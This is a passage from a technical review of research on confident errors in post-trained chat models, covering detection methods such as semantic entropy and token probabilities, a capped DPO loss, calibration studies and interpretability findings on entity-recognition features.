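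Huang and colleagues also tested three of the chat models without the usual chat formatting. The models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions, and the researchers concluded that changes to the weights account for most of the increase. The counts don't support that conclusion for every model, because removing the formatting eliminated 47% of the confident errors for Mistral-7B, 59% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for an older Llama model. Chat services use the formatting, so their users would face the higher rate of confident errors.

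### Resampling and other defences

Running the model again might still expose a confident error if the answer changes. With ten samples at a temperature of 0.7, Mistral-7B repeated the identical false answer for 68.4% of its confident errors, and Qwen3-8B did so for 72.3%. At a temperature of 1, Mistral-7B's figure fell to 44.1%, but it mostly gave other false answers instead, and only 12.4% of the samples contained the right answer.

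Farquhar and colleagues measure how well a method detects wrong answers by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a right answer looks more certain than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning, fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on chat models.

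The reported AUROC of 0.51 seems to contradict the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues measured on chat models from 2023. The choice of answers probably explains much of the gap. When *The Alignment Paradox* considers only answers with at least 95% confidence, agreement between samples has an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B, close to the reported 0.51. Agreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones well if the test includes only answers on which samples nearly always agree. Farquhar and colleagues didn't restrict their test this way.

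The two-answer remedy from Kalai and colleagues' experiment removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors but only about a seventh of its correct answers, which also suggests that the uncertainty signal is still present in larger models.

Huang and colleagues tested five defences that need no retraining: telling the model to admit uncertainty, asking it to review its answer, checking agreement between samples, DoLa, and abstaining when entropy is high. They didn't test beam search or an uncertainty penalty. No defence removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while preserving at least 97% of the correct answers.

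This limit depends heavily on the 97% requirement. Telling Qwen3-8B to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident removed 75% of its confident errors but also 35% of its confident correct answers. Applied to the counts in the table above, that would avoid about 1,320 errors and lose about 1,790 correct answers. The trade is worthwhile if an error does more than about 1.35 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Other defences did not offer a similar compromise. One Llama-based model withdrew nearly all of its answers when asked to review them, including 98% of the correct ones.

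### What post-training changes, and a proposed fix

Developers of most chat models release only the base and final versions. The Tülu 3 project published its Llama-based model after every training stage, so researchers can see at which stage confident errors appear. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The last is reinforcement learning.

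| Stage | Confident errors | Wrong among confident answers (%) | Entropy at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4 | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8 | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 12 | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 13 | 1.94 |

Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the DPO loss. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, multiplied by a constant. The loss for a pair is

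−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

Its slope is −σ(−m), which approaches zero as m grows but never reaches it. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between the two answers, even if the model has no information that supports either one.

Their fix puts a ceiling on m:

M = 3.8 × e^(−H/ln|V|)

Here H is the starting model's entropy at the first token, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Once m reaches M, the slope is zero and the pair no longer affects training. The ceiling is slightly lower where the starting model is uncertain. With Mistral-7B's vocabulary, raising the entropy from 0 to 1 lowers it from 3.8 to about 3.5. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, a fixed ceiling worked almost as well as the adjustable one. Ordinary DPO led to 153 confident errors, the fixed ceiling to 142 and the adjustable one to 138.

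They continued training the chat version of Mistral-7B on 3,000 pairs of answers:

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, with ceiling | Accuracy, DPO (%) | Accuracy, with ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8 | 47.5 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9 | 47.6 |

After eight passes, the model trained with the ceiling made 35.3% fewer confident errors than the one trained without it. The ceiling mainly kept the extra training from adding errors. Compared with the 1,615 confident errors the chat model made before this training, the model trained with the ceiling made only 3.5% fewer after eight passes and 8.4% fewer after ten.

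A fairer test applies the ceiling before most of the damage occurs. Starting from Tülu 3's supervised stage, two passes of DPO led to 132 confident errors without the ceiling and 94 with it. The ceiling also made the remaining errors easier to find. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, agreement between samples detected errors with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.51 after ordinary DPO.

### When confidence still matches meaning

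Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied when a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer matches how often that answer is correct. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments with models of up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly.

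Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument about the training loss. Suppose a model gives its most common answer a probability of 70% on certain questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability would reduce the loss, so pretraining should already have done it. The model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before writing the first token, how its answers will be distributed. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a model's answer distribution from the question alone. Models whose answer distributions were predicted well were also better calibrated.

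The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning, since these don't train a model to match the distribution of real text. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the DPO version was badly calibrated, while the base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning did better. Step-by-step reasoning can also break calibration, because the model can't predict its final answer before it has reasoned. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics became underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, even when many samples gave other answers.

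A badly calibrated model's confidence can still help identify answers that are likely to be wrong. If a model is right 75% of the time when its confidence is 0.95 and 30% of the time when its confidence is 0.6, it is overconfident in both cases, but its higher-confidence answers are still more reliable. Mattei and Loureiro note that developers have used temperature scaling, fitted to questions with known answers, to restore calibration. This can correct general overconfidence, but it doesn't help much if the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

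Post-training also makes models' answers less varied when a request has many good ones, and developers can partly reverse this. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained models to draw numbers from stated distributions. The trained models spread their probability over 10 to 100 times as many first tokens when asked for things such as a random city. This added variety doesn't show whether a model is uncertain about a fact.

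### Signals that survive in the output

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, measured how well the probability of a whole answer ranks answers by quality, with 100 being a perfect ranking. They included Zephyr, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO. In the experiments for *The Alignment Paradox*, Zephyr's confident errors rose from 13 to 655 during that training, but its probabilities still scored 65 in *Decoding Uncertainty* on TriviaQA with greedy decoding. A Llama 2 chat model scored 63 and a Llama 3 model only 21.

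Beam search gave worse uncertainty estimates than greedy decoding for all three models, averaged over question answering, summarisation, translation and coding. On BBC summaries, the probability of the text was almost useless as a guide to factual consistency, with scores between −6 and 3 for both decoders. Many early beam-search remedies were designed for this task.

Tests on larger models show that the signals can fail separately. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested GPT-5.4 and three other models using ten samples for most questions. They compared standard semantic entropy with a version that uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups, and with a score based on token probabilities. The AUROC values for GPT-5.4 were:

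| Questions | Semantic entropy | Degrees of similarity | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Questions needing several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Long financial documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
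| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Standard semantic entropy was close to chance on four of the seven datasets. It is zero whenever all the samples have the same meaning, which happened for 39% to 99% of hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset. In those cases, token probabilities often still showed some uncertainty, but they weren't reliable either, since 21% to 56% of these hallucinations looked more certain than a typical correct answer.

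None of the sets had more than 200 questions, and the one on long documents had 30. With 200 questions split evenly between right and wrong answers, the margin of error for an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.08. Token probabilities led by much more than that on reading comprehension, but many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Outside developers also can't compute the token-probability score for GPT-6 models when reasoning is on.

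### Signals inside the network

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues also examine how a confident error forms, using next-token scores from intermediate layers, as DoLa does. Through roughly the first 85% of Mistral-7B's layers, the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores. In the last few layers the gap grew to more than 4, and a gap of 4 makes the leading token about 55 times as likely as the next. The scores showed the same pattern when the model was confident and correct.

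For obscure PopQA questions that the chat model answered confidently and wrongly, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42. For TriviaQA questions the median rank was 6, so a wide beam might include the right answer. But the correct token's score was on average almost 10 points below that of the false token, making it roughly 18,000 times less likely. An entropy penalty couldn't close that gap at the first step because both tokens receive the same penalty there.

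The activations contained more information about whether an answer was right than the ranking of tokens did. After ten passes of ordinary DPO, simple classifiers trained on Mistral-7B's activations separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80, depending on the layer. This is evidence against the paper's statement that the model's internal state gives no early warning.

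Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, identified a specific signal of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks activations down into a small number of directions from a large dictionary. One direction was active mainly at the end of known names and another mainly at the end of unknown ones. The second also responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

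The researchers also found how these directions affect recall in the smaller Gemma model. Certain attention heads normally carry facts about a name to the place where the model writes its answer, and they paid less attention to the name when it was unknown. Adding the "unknown" direction to the activations reduced this attention even for a known name, while adding the "known" direction increased it.

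The researchers found these directions in the base model, but they also affect whether the chat model declines to answer. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar items, and removing it made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but it made up an answer when the researchers added the "known" direction.

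That example shows that the signal can cause a hallucination, but on average, adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly. The added vectors were also about twice as large as the activations. Effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller Gemma model's direct answers also reflected the signal poorly. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unfamiliar item, it still leaned towards "yes".

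Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. When the researchers switched on the "known" features for an invented person, Michael Batkin, Claude claimed that he played chess. The mechanism suggests that confident errors can also arise without intervention, when recognising a name suppresses the refusal even though the model hasn't learned the fact it was asked for.

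Ferrando and colleagues found another signal that concerns the question as a whole. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, a direction associated with undisclosed information was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73, and a program could read it before the model began to answer.

### Whether the largest models behave the same way

*The Alignment Paradox* gives little evidence about the effect of model size. Qwen3-14B made more confident errors than Qwen3-8B, but Mistral-Nemo-12B made fewer than Mistral-7B. Nakkiran and colleagues covered a wider range of sizes and found no link between accuracy and calibration in base models that answered directly. They also found little link among overconfident models, except that a more accurate model has less room to be overconfident.

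Abstention rates are better evidence about current models. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon is usually right when it answers and declines most of the questions it can't answer, so it must have some way to separate what it has learned from what it hasn't. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses much more often. Its uncertainty may be harder to detect, or its training may just favour answering anyway. Abstention rates don't show which explanation is right, or whether the signal appears in token probabilities or in the agreement between samples.

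A direct test would use large models whose developers release the base version and the version after each stage of post-training. Researchers would ask every version the same questions, with and without reasoning, and take at least 20 samples per question. They would then compare how well token probabilities, agreement between samples, and classifiers trained on activations separate right answers from wrong ones. They would calculate AUROC for all answers and separately for those with at least 95% confidence, to avoid the selection problem in the figure of 0.51. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers in each group, the margin of error for an AUROC near chance would be about 0.04.

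They should also report what share of errors the model makes confidently, because that share may rise as models learn more, even if total errors fall. Only the developers of the leading closed models could run the whole test on them, because outsiders can't read the activations.
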